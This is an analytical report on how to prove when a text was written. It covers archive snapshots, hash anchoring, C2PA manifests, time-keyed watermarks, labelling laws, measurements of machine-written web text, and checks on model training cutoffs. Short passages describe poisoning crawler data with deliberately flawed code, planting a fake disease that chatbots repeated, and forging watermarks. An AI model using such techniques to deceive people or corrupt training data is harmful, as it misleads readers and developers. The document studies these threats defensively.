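In 2018 the American television host Joy-Ann Reid said that someone had tampered with old posts on her blog, with the archived copies, or with both. The Internet Archive denied that anyone had hacked its copies. Aturban and colleagues point out that an independent record that the copies had not changed would have made a stronger case.

"Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web" reports a test of whether outsiders could use hashes to show that a snapshot had stayed the same. The researchers loaded 16,627 snapshots from 17 archives 39 times each over 442 days, and each time computed a single hash covering the page and everything embedded in it. The hash changed at least once for 88.45% of the snapshots, and about a sixth of those gave a different hash on every visit.

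Most such changes happen without tampering. An archive may update its banner, or a newly captured image may now be the closest in time to the page's capture. Nelson shows an archived US Fish and Wildlife Service page that displayed an eagle, then a tiger when reloaded, then a mountain. A changed hash of a replayed page is therefore almost useless as evidence of tampering. Hashing only the main file would avoid many of these false alarms, but it would miss changes to the rest of the page.

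The more promising approach is to anchor hashes of the original responses, before the archive's software prepares them for display. The Internet Archive already publishes such hashes. If someone had anchored the forum thread's hash in October, the Archive could not later replace the stored page without causing a mismatch. Doing this for every snapshot would be feasible, since the hashes of 900 billion pages, at 32 bytes each, would take up about 29 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives.

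### The 2017 anchoring

In 2017 Todd used OpenTimestamps to anchor about 750 million files from the Internet Archive, with one Merkle tree and a single Bitcoin transaction. The files were books, films, songs, documents and software, although Bitcoin Magazine's headline called them the entire Internet Archive. Digital Journal reported at the time that the Wayback Machine's web page snapshots were not yet included. Todd hoped to add them later with the Archive's help.

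The top hash is still in the Bitcoin ledger, but it is of little use without the roughly 30 hashes that connect each file to it. A search page originally provided them, but a Mastodon user named verpcr noted that it had been down for more than five years. Todd replied that there had been no progress on working with the Archive, and that he understood some people there wanted nothing to do with Bitcoin. OpenTimestamps' current front page, *A timestamping proof standard*, lets visitors stamp and verify their own files but not search the Archive.

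Anyone who saved a file's proof while the search page worked can still check it. Everyone else would need a surviving copy of the proofs or a tree rebuilt from the same 750 million hashes in the same arrangement. This is a loss because a valid proof would show that a scanned book existed in 2017, years before anyone could have used today's language models to forge it.

### Snapshots in court

WS-DL notes that US courts have accepted web archives as evidence that a page existed at a particular time. Under the federal rules, whoever presents a snapshot must first give the court enough evidence to conclude that the snapshot is what they claim. Usually an Internet Archive employee testifies or signs an affidavit about how the Wayback Machine works and confirms that the printout matches the Archive's records. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled that a judge should not have accepted a Wayback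 Machine page as accurate without such evidence, because people can reasonably question the accuracy of a private archive.

Even after the court admits the snapshot, the other side can dispute how much it proves. An Archive employee can confirm what the Archive's records contain, but not what the forum's server showed to other visitors in October. If the replies came from a separate file, the research group's lawyer should ask for that file's capture time as well as the date in the banner.

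## What do provenance labels and signatures say about time?

A web archive has a copy of a page only if its crawler happened to visit it. An author who wants to prove a date can instead have software attach a signed record to a file when creating the file. This record, called a provenance manifest, lists who or what made the file and how it has changed since. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the main open standard for manifests and reports that more than 6,000 members and affiliates have live applications of it (C2PA, 2026).

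Suppose the forum answer's author first saved it as a PDF on 14 October 2025, using software that attached a manifest. The manifest can prove that date only if it includes a part that the standard makes optional.

### The parts of a manifest

C2PA's *Content Credentials* defines the parts, which the software produces in this order:

1. **Assertions.** These are separate statements about the file, such as the program that made it, the edits, or a date.
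2. **Binding.** One assertion contains a hash of the file, leaving out the space that the manifest itself will occupy.
3. **Claim.** This lists the assertions, with a hash of each.
4. **Signature.** The software signs the claim with the signer's secret key.
5. **Timestamp.** If the software contacts an outside authority, the authority returns an RFC 3161 token for the signature.

If someone changes the PDF, it no longer matches the binding. If they also change the binding, it no longer matches the claim, and a changed claim no longer matches the signature. A timestamp token for the signature therefore also dates the claim, the binding and the PDF.

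The signer doesn't vouch for every assertion. The claim has one list for assertions the signer makes and another for those the software gathered. Information a person typed in belongs in the second list, so if the author typed "14 October 2025" into a form, only the author vouches for that date. The same applies to a photo's ordinary metadata. C2PA gives the example of a GPS location, which the signature can protect from later changes without making the signer responsible for its accuracy.

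Validation software confirms only that a manifest belongs to the file, is well-formed and has not changed since it was signed, so a manifest with a false date can still pass.

### Why the outside timestamp matters

A manifest can include a signing time supplied by the signer, which C2PA calls a "claimed" time. Suppose the signer's certificate is valid for 2025 and 2026. In June 2026 the signer could sign a new PDF and enter 14 October 2025 as the signing time. Checking software would find nothing wrong, because the certificate was valid on both days. Even if the signing software reads the time from the computer's clock instead of letting the signer enter it, the signer can set the clock back to October.

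To forge a timestamp token, a forger would need the timestamping authority's help or its key. C2PA asks software to get a token "if possible". C2PA (2025) also describes a trust list of timestamping authorities, which lets checking software reject a token from an authority that a forger set up.

A manifest without a token also stops being valid when the signer's certificate expires or the issuer revokes it, because nobody can tell whether the signature was made before that happened. C2PA says a manifest with a token can pass validation indefinitely, but this holds only if someone renews the token before its own signature weakens.

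Software that is offline at the time of signing can't get a token, so C2PA lets someone add one later as "proof of existence". If the author's laptop next went online on 20 October, the token would prove that the PDF existed by the 20th, but the only evidence that it existed six days earlier would still be the signer's own claim.

### Why plain text loses its label

A PDF or a photo has room for a manifest beside its content. Plain text has only characters, and when somebody copies a paragraph from a web page into a chat, only the characters move. Version 2.3 of the C2PA standard, announced in February 2026, added plain text documents. According to Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, version 2.4 has three methods:

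| Method | Where the manifest goes | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | In the page's hidden header, or in a separate file that the header links to | Someone copies the visible text, or the linked file disappears |
| Structured text, such as program code | In a comment, in full or as a link | Someone deletes the comment |
| Unstructured text | In invisible characters at the end | Someone copies only part of the text, or a program removes the characters |

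The third method uses variation selectors, 256 invisible characters that normally specify which form of the preceding character to display. A byte has 256 possible values, so each selector can stand for one byte. A 10-kilobyte manifest would add 10,000 invisible characters to a forum post of perhaps 1,200 visible ones.

These characters can survive copying and pasting, but only if the copied portion includes the end of the text. Someone who quotes only the first paragraph leaves the manifest behind, and even with the manifest, the hash would not match a partial copy. Removing the characters on purpose takes one line of code. Encypher's library has a function that extracts the manifest and returns the text without it.

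Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, object that this use of variation selectors breaks the rules of Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. Unicode has deprecated or abandoned several earlier schemes for invisible annotations, partly because such characters can disrupt searching and display. Constable and Hadley accept that C2PA's design is unlikely to cause either problem, but developers who follow the Unicode rules have no reason to make their programs preserve the characters.

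An author can still prove a date when copies lose the manifest, because one intact original with its token is enough. The loss affects readers who find a pasted copy and have no original to check.

C2PA has a partial remedy for files that have lost their manifests. A publisher can store manifests in a searchable repository and find the right one from a fingerprint of the content or a hidden watermark. C2PA calls this a soft binding and forbids using it in place of the exact hash, because similar files can match too.

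### Signed statements in a public log

A signer who gets a private token can still discard the signed statement if it becomes embarrassing. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, addressed this in June 2026 with an architecture called SCITT (supply chain integrity, transparency and trust). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that keeps signed statements in a transparency log.

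A software company might sign the statement "version 4.1 passed our security tests" and send it to the service. The service checks the signature, applies its published rules, adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt containing an inclusion proof. It also records when it added the statement. The company can register a correction later, but the original stays in the log.

The standard deals with software, but the service doesn't need to interpret what it registers, so a statement could be about a text and contain only its hash. The forum author could have registered such a statement in October with two unrelated services and kept both receipts. The registration time would then come from the services' clocks instead of the author's. As Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge, people can still sign false statements, but the log makes those statements permanent and traceable to a key.

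Software packages already use similar logs. For example, the download page for Encypher's own library links the hash of each released file to a specific version of the source code and gives an entry number in Sigstore, a public log. SCITT itself is less finished. *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), which specifies how programs should communicate with a SCITT service, was still a draft in May 2026.

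### Watermarks that record a time

A watermark has no attachment to lose because it is in the choice of words. A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each from candidates with different probabilities. In the most common scheme, the generator uses a secret key and the preceding text to split the vocabulary into a green half and a red half for each token, and makes the green tokens somewhat more likely. Anyone with the key can repeat the splits and count the green tokens, which make up about half of ordinary text and a much larger share of watermarked text.

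If green and red tokens start out equally likely, adding a bias δ to the scores of the green ones raises their share to

e^δ / (1 + e^δ)

which is 92% for δ = 2.5. The generator can also send a message, by favouring green where the message has a 1 and red where it has a 0. (Watermarks that authors plant in their own texts to detect training are a separate use.)

The obvious way to record a date is to make the date the message, but then the company running the model can enter any date it likes. Che, Du and Gao (2026), in *TimeMark*, put the time in the key instead. Each period, for example each minute, has its own key, computed from the previous one:

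Kₜ = H(Kₜ₋₁)

H is a hash function, so nobody can compute yesterday's key from today's. Only a tamper-resistant device under a regulator's supervision keeps the old keys. The message is a random 10-bit string, new for each text, which an error-correcting code expands to 63 bits.

To date a text, an examiner tries the key for every minute in question. With each key, the examiner reads the 63 bits from the later part of the text to recover the random string, then checks the first 315 tokens, whose green and red halves depended on both the key and that string. The examiner accepts the minute if at least 65% of these tokens fall in the expected half, since a wrong key should give about 50%.

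Che and colleagues generated 800 watermarked texts and 800 ordinary ones with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The method dated all the watermarked texts correctly and none of the ordinary ones. They report this as 100% accuracy, but 800 successes are also compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.4%.

The test was also easier than a real dispute. For each text, the researchers tried only five keys, the correct one and its neighbours. Searching a whole year would mean trying 525,600 keys, one for each minute. The researchers estimate that a wrong key passes the check with a probability of about 4.8 × 10⁻⁸, so a year-long search would give an unmarked text a false date about once in 40 cases. A stricter threshold would reduce this, but the watermarked texts' average score of 77% was already well below the theoretical 92%.

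The method needs at least 945 tokens, or roughly 660 words, so a 200-word forum post is too short. It also needs unedited text, because each split depends on a hash of everything before it. Changing one word near the beginning would scramble all the later splits. Even watermarks designed to survive editing can fail after heavy paraphrasing or translation.

A forged watermark is a more serious danger for evidence than a missing one because it makes a false date look proven, rather than just leaving the date unproved. Che and colleagues cite an earlier attack on ordinary watermarks in which about 30,000 queries to a model produced imitations that fooled the detector more than 80% of the time. They argue that random messages prevent this, but they did not test TimeMark against an attack.

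Protection against the company depends on audits. If the company secretly saved the key from 14 October, it could use that key in June to backdate a text. It could also date a text too late, because anyone who has today's key can compute tomorrow's. A late date would not help somebody claim priority, but it could make an old benchmark question look new.

TimeMark could still show that a text is newer than its stated date, which ordinary timestamps can't do. If a forum post dated October 2025 had a watermark from March 2026, the October date would be false. This would catch only a careless forger, because anyone can run an open model on their own computer without adding a watermark.

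### Searching records of generated text

Chatbot companies could also keep searchable records of their models' output. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions* proposes letting readers highlight a passage and see exact matches elsewhere on the web. Optionally, companies would also let search engines index the output of their free models, with a dated page for each conversation.

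A match between the forum answer and a chatbot record from 3 March 2026 would be a good reason to doubt the answer's October date, but not proof, because models sometimes repeat older text word for word. A record from October would support the critic, provided the company had not changed it. The company could remove most of the doubt about changes by anchoring a hash of each day's records.

The proposal has large gaps even if companies cooperate. It leaves out paid models, and changing a word can prevent an exact match. Publishing conversations also threatens privacy, because readers may be able to guess a user's questions from the answers. The proposal suggests removing personal details, shuffling the answers and letting users request removal. It also considers making users opt in, but says this could greatly reduce reliability.

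### What a missing label shows

The absence of a label does not show that a person wrote a text, or that the text is older than the labels. On the first point, the Federation of American Scientists notes that a passage with no match may be original text from either a person or a machine.

A missing label can still be weak evidence that a person wrote a text when nobody has a reason to hide its origin. Suppose a forum has 500 posts by people and 500 by models, and 300 of the model-written posts have a detectable label. Of the 700 posts without a label, 500 are by people, so a missing label raises the chance that a person wrote a post from 50% to 71%.

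That calculation fails for the critic's forty posts. A forger would have used a model without a watermark or removed the label, so the posts would have no labels whether they were real or forged, and the missing labels don't change the odds of forgery.

Similarly, a missing label doesn't prove that text is old. A real forum post from 2015 has no manifest because nobody was attaching them to forum posts then, and a post generated this morning on a home computer has none either. A label also doesn't prove that a machine wrote the text, since people can imitate watermarks.

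### Labelling laws

Laws that require labels would make machine text easier to recognise when nobody tries to hide its origin. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format. Under the Act, this requirement starts on 2 August 2026, although the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to give systems already on the market until February 2027. Constable and Hadley reported in January 2026 that Microsoft would argue for leaving plain text out of enforcement.

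The Act separately requires whoever publishes generated text on matters of public interest to disclose that it was generated. This duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, so a machine-written news article can lawfully have no visible label. Article 50 does not require a date.

China's labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require visible labels on many kinds of generated content, including text, and hidden labels in file metadata. The hidden label must identify the content as generated, name the provider or give its code, and include a reference number for the content. It does not have to include a time, and text copied out of a file loses the metadata anyway.

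California's AI Transparency Act, which the legislature moved to start on 2 August 2026, comes closest to requiring a date. Providers with more than a million monthly users must include a hidden disclosure giving the time and date the content was created or altered, as far as this is feasible and reasonable. But the requirement covers images, video and audio, not text, and providers may take the time from their own clocks.

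None of the three laws requires a timestamp that outsiders can verify. Legislators could require either a timestamp token from an independent authority, which the C2PA standard already supports, or a daily anchored hash of each provider's output records. Neither requirement would affect the people most likely to backdate text, because they can generate it on their own computers.

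## Which methods hold up against masses of backdated synthetic text?

The threat from backdated text depends partly on how much machine-generated text already exists, which researchers have recently measured in large samples of the web.

### How much web text is machine-written

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful estimate of how many web pages contain AI text. The researchers sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. By the last snapshot, about 24% of pages (95% range 22.9% to 24.4%) contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share was near zero before 2022, and since January 2025 it has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year. It is 32.8% for English-only pages and 5.8% for .gov sites.

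These figures correct for the detectors' mistakes. Pages from before 2022 should contain almost no machine text, so the researchers treated nearly every flag on them as a false alarm. An open detector from the company Pangram wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. The researchers used texts of known origin to estimate how much machine text the detectors miss. This part of the correction is weakest for other languages, where the open detector caught only 36% of machine text. The estimate also leaves out pages with fewer than 500 characters and counts a forum thread as one page, even if many people wrote in it.

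Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used the same open detector in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* and found signs of AI in only 10% of English pages from July 2026. Their figure is lower partly because they didn't correct for machine text that the detector missed, and partly because they used a stricter threshold, which flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Together, the two studies suggest a share somewhere between a tenth and a third of English pages.

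Both figures include old pages that are still online. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in 35%. But only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date in their code, according to the methodology Pew Research Center published with the essay. The estimate also relies on those dates being accurate, so a page generated recently but dated 2019 counted as old.

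Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, avoided this problem by dating each page from its first capture by the Internet Archive. They found that about 35% of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. A site's owner can't backdate a first capture, but the Archive may first capture a page years after it was written, which would make the share of machine text look too low. Their detector, Pangram's commercial model, made no mistakes on texts of more than 50 words, but they tested only 20 machine-written and 20 human texts of each length. Identifying all 20 machine-written texts correctly is compatible with missing up to 14% of machine text.

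*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) judged whole websites by 15 pages each and found that 20.9% of those archived between January and July 2026 were mostly machine-written, up from 2.0% in late 2022. The method wrongly labelled only 0.12% of human-written sites as machine-written, but its open detector misses text from the newest models, so the true share is probably higher. The share was lower in newspapers, where *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) found AI use in around 9% of 186,512 articles. Search Engine Journal reports the highest figure, an estimate by the search marketing firm Graphite that AI mainly wrote 49.9% of new English-language articles in early 2026. Graphite counted only articles, so its figure doesn't necessarily conflict with the academic ones.

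Most of this text has no false date, and the people who produced it weren't trying to deceive anyone about its age. The studies therefore show how easily people produce machine text in bulk, but not how much of it is backdated.

### Text planted in bulk

Small amounts of planted text have already fooled people and models. In early 2024 a research team invented a disease called bixonimania and described it in two blog posts and two preprints, papers that no reviewer had checked. All four documents had genuine dates. The lead author's made-up name translates as "lying loser", according to Smithsonian Magazine, but Futurism reports that Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity still presented the disease as real. Three researchers then cited the preprints in a medical journal paper that was later withdrawn, according to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*.

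Other operations are much larger. The Decoder's *NewsGuard identifies nearly 1,000 unreliable AI bot websites in 16 languages* reports an older count of 966 mostly machine-written sites with names like those of established news outlets. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) collected 2,646 French articles from 84 false news sites in a pro-Russian campaign. They found parts of the model's instructions on 50 of the sites. One article still included a ten-point checklist, with orders to remove mentions of other media, condemn President Macron and write positively about Putin.

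Some people publish text only for crawlers to read. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines tools that website owners use against AI companies. Some trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages. Another, Poison Fountain, supplies text and code with deliberate errors. Common Crawl had stored 564 distinct documents from three such sources, and one page from a maze had reached FineWeb, a public training dataset. Of the code samples from Poison Fountain, 66.5% had defects such as invented facts or broken logic. Yet 93.6% of the samples passed a public filter for training data, which checks a document's form, and real code passed at almost the same rate (95.0%).

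These are cases of mass planting, and the known cases of backdating, such as Craig Wright's cryptographic key, are much smaller. But a program that can publish 2,646 articles can also date them all to 2015, and the known cases exclude any forgeries that went undetected.

### Three opponents

What a method can prove depends on when the forger acts. Three kinds of opponent matter here:

- A *backdater* makes text after a dispute has begun and gives it an earlier date. The critic's forty forum posts may come from one.
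- A *stockpiler* timestamps masses of text today, keeps it private, and years later reveals whichever pieces suit the dispute.
- A *planter* publishes false pages and gets an archive to capture them. This requires no break-in, since any user can ask the Internet Archive to save any public page, as *The Archive Query Log* (2023) notes.

The stockpiler and the planter have to guess in advance what people will argue about. That used to be a serious obstacle, but now that text is easy to generate, they can prepare for thousands of possible disputes.

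| Method | Against a backdater | Against a stockpiler | Against a planter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document dates | Fail, because the forger sets them | May be true, but don't reveal the discarded versions | Fail, because the archive copies the false date with the page |
| Number of agreeing sources | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| AI-text detectors | Help if the claimed date is before 2022 | Help little, because the text really is as old as its timestamp | Catch some false pages |
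| Snapshots | Hold if the archive is honest | Hold, because secret text has no public snapshot | Give the right capture date for a false page |
| Signatures | Hold only with an outside timestamp or a trusted signer | Help if the signer's commitments are public and complete | Expose impostors if the real publisher signs its pages |
| Anchored hashes | Hold | Prove the date, but allow selective reveal | Prove the date of a false page |

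Counting sources fails in every column because one person can produce all of them. Crude operations leave signs of this. In the pro-Russian campaign, nearly 10% of articles shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% in a comparable set from the mainstream press. A more careful operator would have the model reword each article to avoid this overlap. Honest people can also create false agreement. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) describes cases from before 2010 in which newspapers repeated invented facts from Wikipedia, and Wikipedia then cited the newspapers as confirmation.

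Detectors estimate whether a machine wrote a text, which can expose a false date only if the claimed date is before machines could write such text. A fluent machine-written essay dated 2015 must be backdated, but a machine-written post dated October 2025 could easily have the right date, because so much new text was machine-written by then. Even a perfect detector therefore couldn't tell whether the critic's forty posts are backdated.

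A forger can't fool good detectors just by mentioning old dates. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) describes a test in which changing every year in 190 documents to 2026 did not alter the verdicts of frontier models acting as detectors. But a forger can run a detector on each text and publish only those that pass. Detectors can also wrongly flag famous old text, because they tend to mistake text that models have memorised for a model's own output. He and Govindan's method, for example, labelled a site with the text of the Bible as machine-written.

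Signatures help most against impostors. Some sites in the pro-Russian campaign posed as real newspapers, including Le Monde and Ouest-France. If Le Monde signed every article, readers would have good reason to doubt an unsigned one with its logo. Signatures don't help against a site that forges articles under its own name.

A snapshot or an anchor stops a backdater, who would have to change a record that others already hold. For snapshots, this depends on who runs the archive, as Archive.today's operator showed. If a planter publishes a false page, both methods will date it correctly. For example, if a planter got an archive to capture a false answer in October 2025, the snapshot would prove that the answer was public by then, but not that it was right or that anybody had read it.

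Someone who stockpiles contradictory versions of a text and later reveals only the one that fits is harder to catch with anchors than with snapshots. Hashes keep the rejected versions secret, whereas anyone could see the contradictions if a thousand versions were published. A public snapshot from the time is therefore better evidence than a private anchor of the same age when the dispute is about what somebody knew or predicted.

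### A detector compared with an anchor

Suppose a search for pages from 2015 returns 1,000 genuine pages and 99,000 backdated ones that a model wrote this year. A detector that catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly rejects 2% of the genuine pages would leave 980 genuine pages and 4,950 fakes, so only about 17% of the remaining pages would be genuine.

Suppose also that somebody anchored 100 of the genuine pages before the flood. A reader who accepts only anchored pages rejects all the backfill, but also rejects the other 900 genuine pages.

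| | Genuine pages kept | Fakes kept | Share genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% |
| Detector | 980 | 4,950 | 17% |
| Detector, with ten times as many fakes | 980 | 49,500 | 2% |
| Anchor required | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Anchor required, with ten times as many fakes | 100 | 0 | 100% |

The forger can defeat the detector by writing more. At $0.50 per million tokens, the extra 891,000 pages would cost about $130 if each had 200 words. The detector would have to catch 99.9% of the original 99,000 fakes for nine in ten of the remaining pages to be genuine. It would have to catch an even larger share if there were more fakes, whereas the number of fakes doesn't affect the anchor.

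The detector in this example is better than some real ones. The open Pangram model caught 72% of fully machine-written English text in one benchmark that Visokay and colleagues used, with a 4.5% false alarm rate. At those rates, nearly 29,000 pages would pass, of which 955, or about 3%, would be genuine. Pangram's commercial model makes far fewer false alarms, flagging only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022. But judging from the overlap figures that Visokay and colleagues give, it missed about 13% of the machine text in the same benchmark. At that rate, nearly 13,000 fakes would pass, and only about 7% of the remaining pages would be genuine.

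Detectors miss less machine-written text when they judge many pages from one source together. He and Govindan's method missed about 15% of machine-written sites when it judged one page per site, but only 1.5% when it judged 15. A forger can avoid this by putting one page on each of many sites, or by posting in forums among real people.

When fakes are rare, a detector's mistakes mostly harm honest writers. He and Govindan calculate that if 5% of sites were mostly machine-written and a detector had a 1% false alarm rate, about one in six of the sites it flagged would be false alarms, even if it caught all the machine-written ones.

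The anchor's perfect score depends on the genuine pages having been anchored before the flood and the fakes not. If a stockpiler had anchored 50,000 fakes alongside the 100 genuine pages, they would all pass. An anchor from 2017 is strong evidence against both opponents, because nobody could generate fluent text on this scale then. An anchor from 2026 still stops a backdater who starts later, but it can't rule out that the text came from a stockpile.

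### The cost of requiring an anchor

The 900 rejected pages are as old as the 100 accepted ones. They were rejected because nobody timestamped them early enough, and nobody can do that retroactively.

The loss would be uneven, because companies, archives and technically minded people are the most likely to have timestamped anything. According to Visokay and colleagues, about two-fifths of usable web pages are on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses and local organisations. A historian who accepted only anchored text would lose most of those pages.

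However, the lack of an anchor is very weak evidence of forgery while few people use anchors, and becomes stronger as more people do. In the example, 1% of all pages are genuine. Among the 99,900 pages without an anchor, 900 are genuine, or 0.9%, so the lack of an anchor makes a page only slightly more doubtful. If people had anchored 900 of the 1,000 genuine pages instead, only 100 of the other 99,100 pages would be genuine, or 0.1%.

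After the detector filters the pages, 5,832 without an anchor remain, of which 882, or about 15%, are genuine. That share is too low to rely on any one of these pages, but high enough to make it worth looking for an independent snapshot or a printed copy. The 100 anchored pages can support conclusions by themselves.

### The proposal to stamp everything at once

In 2023 the proposer of the plan to timestamp all public content argued that each month's delay would do lasting harm. Generators will probably improve faster than detectors, so people may eventually have to doubt any text that could be recent. But if a text was timestamped in 2023, readers only have to consider whether someone forged it with the tools of 2023, however good later tools become.

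The proposer also thought it would be cheap, at a five-figure sum each year including labour and backups. The hashes for about 780 billion archived pages, and the trees above them, would take up some 50 terabytes, which would fit on a few hundred dollars' worth of hard drives. Commenters replied that a single engineer would cost $130,000 to $250,000 a year, and that computing the hashes would mean reading more than 100 petabytes of stored files. The proposer agreed that the budget was probably too low.

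A more basic objection was that the Internet Archive already meets this need. It records when it captured each page, and it would be very surprising if it had backdated any. One commenter added that this makes anchoring much less urgent. If the Archive captures a page in May and somebody anchors the Archive's records in June, the anchor proves that the records already gave the May date in June. That is enough for anybody who trusts the Archive as it was in June, so the anchoring only has to happen before the Archive becomes untrustworthy.

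The proposer conceded part of this but pointed out that hackers, a government or a corrupt employee could compromise any archive. Nobody would know in advance when that would happen, so nobody can plan around a deadline of "before the Archive becomes untrustworthy".

Events since then have supported each side on different points. Nobody has shown that the Internet Archive backdated a capture, which favours the objectors. The falsified snapshots at archive.today favour the proposer, because an operator there did what the objectors considered very unlikely at a better-run archive. The growing number of publishers that block the Internet Archive weakens the claim that the Archive is enough, but it doesn't strengthen the case for stamping the Archive's collection, since pages it never captured can't be stamped.

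The measurements of machine text are the clearest evidence for the proposer. Almost all web text was still human in February 2023, so a stamp on the whole web then would have separated that text from nearly everything language models have added since. By August 2026, about a quarter of web pages contained machine text, and a stamp made then would have covered those pages too, along with anything stockpilers and planters had already prepared.

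Nobody carried out the plan, but one person did stamp part of the world's books and papers. The forum post *timestamping through the Singularity* notes that the Internet Archive had been unwilling to cooperate and describes how its author turned to two unofficial libraries with about 90 million journal articles and 7 million books. Downloading them all would have taken some 100 terabytes, so the author instead stamped the libraries' torrent files, which contain hashes of pieces of the books and articles and take up only a couple of gigabytes. Stamping hashes of the books themselves would have been more direct, but the author feared that publishing those hashes would show who had downloaded copyrighted files.

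This saves a lot of space but makes the proof more fragile. To check a book, someone must still have the right torrent file and the book in exactly the same form, packed with the other files in its batch. The torrent files also rely on SHA-1, which is weak against collisions, although a forger replacing an old book would need a second preimage, which is harder to find.

On balance, the objectors were right about pages that several independent archives hold, since a forger would have to change every copy, but the proposer was right about text with a single keeper, such as a company's email or a forum thread that only one archive captured. The chance to anchor those keepers' records in 2023 has passed, but anchoring them now would still protect them against later forgery.

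### Collections frozen before late 2022

Collections that nobody has been able to change since before November 2022 already provide some of what mass stamping would have, because they are a reference stock of text from before the flood. Common Crawl's older releases are the largest example. They average 1.6 billion usable pages per crawl, and many institutions have held copies for years. If a page is dated 2014 and an identical copy is in the October 2014 release, a forger can't have written it this year.

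Researchers also rely on these releases as samples of human writing. He and Govindan used 10,000 sites from the October 2014 crawl to train and test their method. Visokay and colleagues used 30 crawls from 2019 to 2021 to measure false alarms. Developers could also train models on such collections to avoid the machine text that has since spread through the web.

The later crawls may contain some machine text. GPT-2 and GPT-3 were in use before 2022, and Visokay and colleagues accept that some of their output reached the web. Pangram's commercial detector flagged almost nothing in those crawls, but Dolezal and colleagues found that an earlier version did not recognise text from two older kinds of OpenAI model. A collection from 2014 is safer because it predates these models, though it has nothing about the following eight years.

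A frozen collection needs protection too. The copies at different institutions could disappear one by one until a single keeper remains, who could then alter the files unnoticed. Anchoring the files' hashes now would make later changes detectable, but it would prove only that the files existed by 2026. The evidence that they are from 2014 would still come from Common Crawl and from those who downloaded them at the time.

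The stock also can't grow, because crawls made after 2022 contain more machine text every year, including the maze pages that Zhang and colleagues traced. The forum post from October 2025 is about three years too recent for any collection of this kind, so only a snapshot or an anchor from that month can support its date.

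## Can a model's training cutoff be checked from outside?

The research group's case also depends on the January 2026 cutoff the developer reported for its model. If the developer had kept adding data until May, the training data could have included the group's March page and the answer on it. Outsiders usually can't search that data, but they can ask the model about events whose dates they know.

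Such questions can disprove a reported cutoff but can't confirm it, as with talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931. If the model gives the exact score of a football match played in April 2026, its training must have included something from April or later. But its training data may still include later text that the questions didn't cover, even if it gets every question about April wrong.

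### Other ways to get an answer right

A correct answer about April disproves a January cutoff only if the model could not have got the answer from outside its training data. A chatbot may have searched the web without showing it. Testers can switch off search tools, but they can be certain that the model isn't searching only if they run an open model on a computer with no internet connection.

A model that states its cutoff correctly may only be copying it from the system prompt, the instructions that a developer or operator puts before the user's question. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) examines the templates that format such prompts for five families of open models, and all five include both a cutoff date and today's date. These dates can also make a model seem not to know things it does know. When certain dates were given as today's, two Llama models lost at least ten percentage points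 of accuracy on a test, and 11% to 52% of their answers contained a refusal or questioned the date.

A model can also answer questions about events after its cutoff correctly by luck. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked one model 252 such questions, and 20 of its answers got full marks. Some were guesses and some were mistakes by the automatic grader. A tester who published only those 20 answers could make an honest developer look dishonest, much as a forecaster can timestamp many predictions and reveal only the correct ones. The tester should therefore publish every question asked. If a model gets eight of ten four-option questions right and the tester asked no others, luck is an unlikely explanation, because random guessing would score that high only about once in 2,400 tries.

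Finally, the developer may have trained the model further after the main run. A correct answer about April would then show that some stage of training used later text, but not which stage. Testers should record the exact model version, because a company can update a hosted model between tests.

### Matching a model to old versions of Wikipedia

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, avoided questions altogether and measured how well a model predicts different versions of the same page. Their measure was perplexity, which for a text of N tokens is

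exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

where p is the probability the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Text like the training data usually has a lower perplexity.

"Dated Data: Tracing Knowledge Cutoffs in Large Language Models" estimates a model's cutoff for Wikipedia using 5,000 of the site's most edited pages, each in monthly versions from April 2016 to April 2023. For every month, it measures the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each page, drops the highest and lowest 2.5% of results, and averages the rest. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia, the date that the model's measured knowledge of that source best matches. A model can have different effective cutoffs for Wikipedia, news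 and tax law, even if its developer reports a single date.

The method worked well for three models trained on the Pile, a public dataset that includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020. Their perplexity was lowest for versions from that month. RedPajama's perplexity was lowest for versions from mid-2019, even though its developers had included a copy from March 2023.

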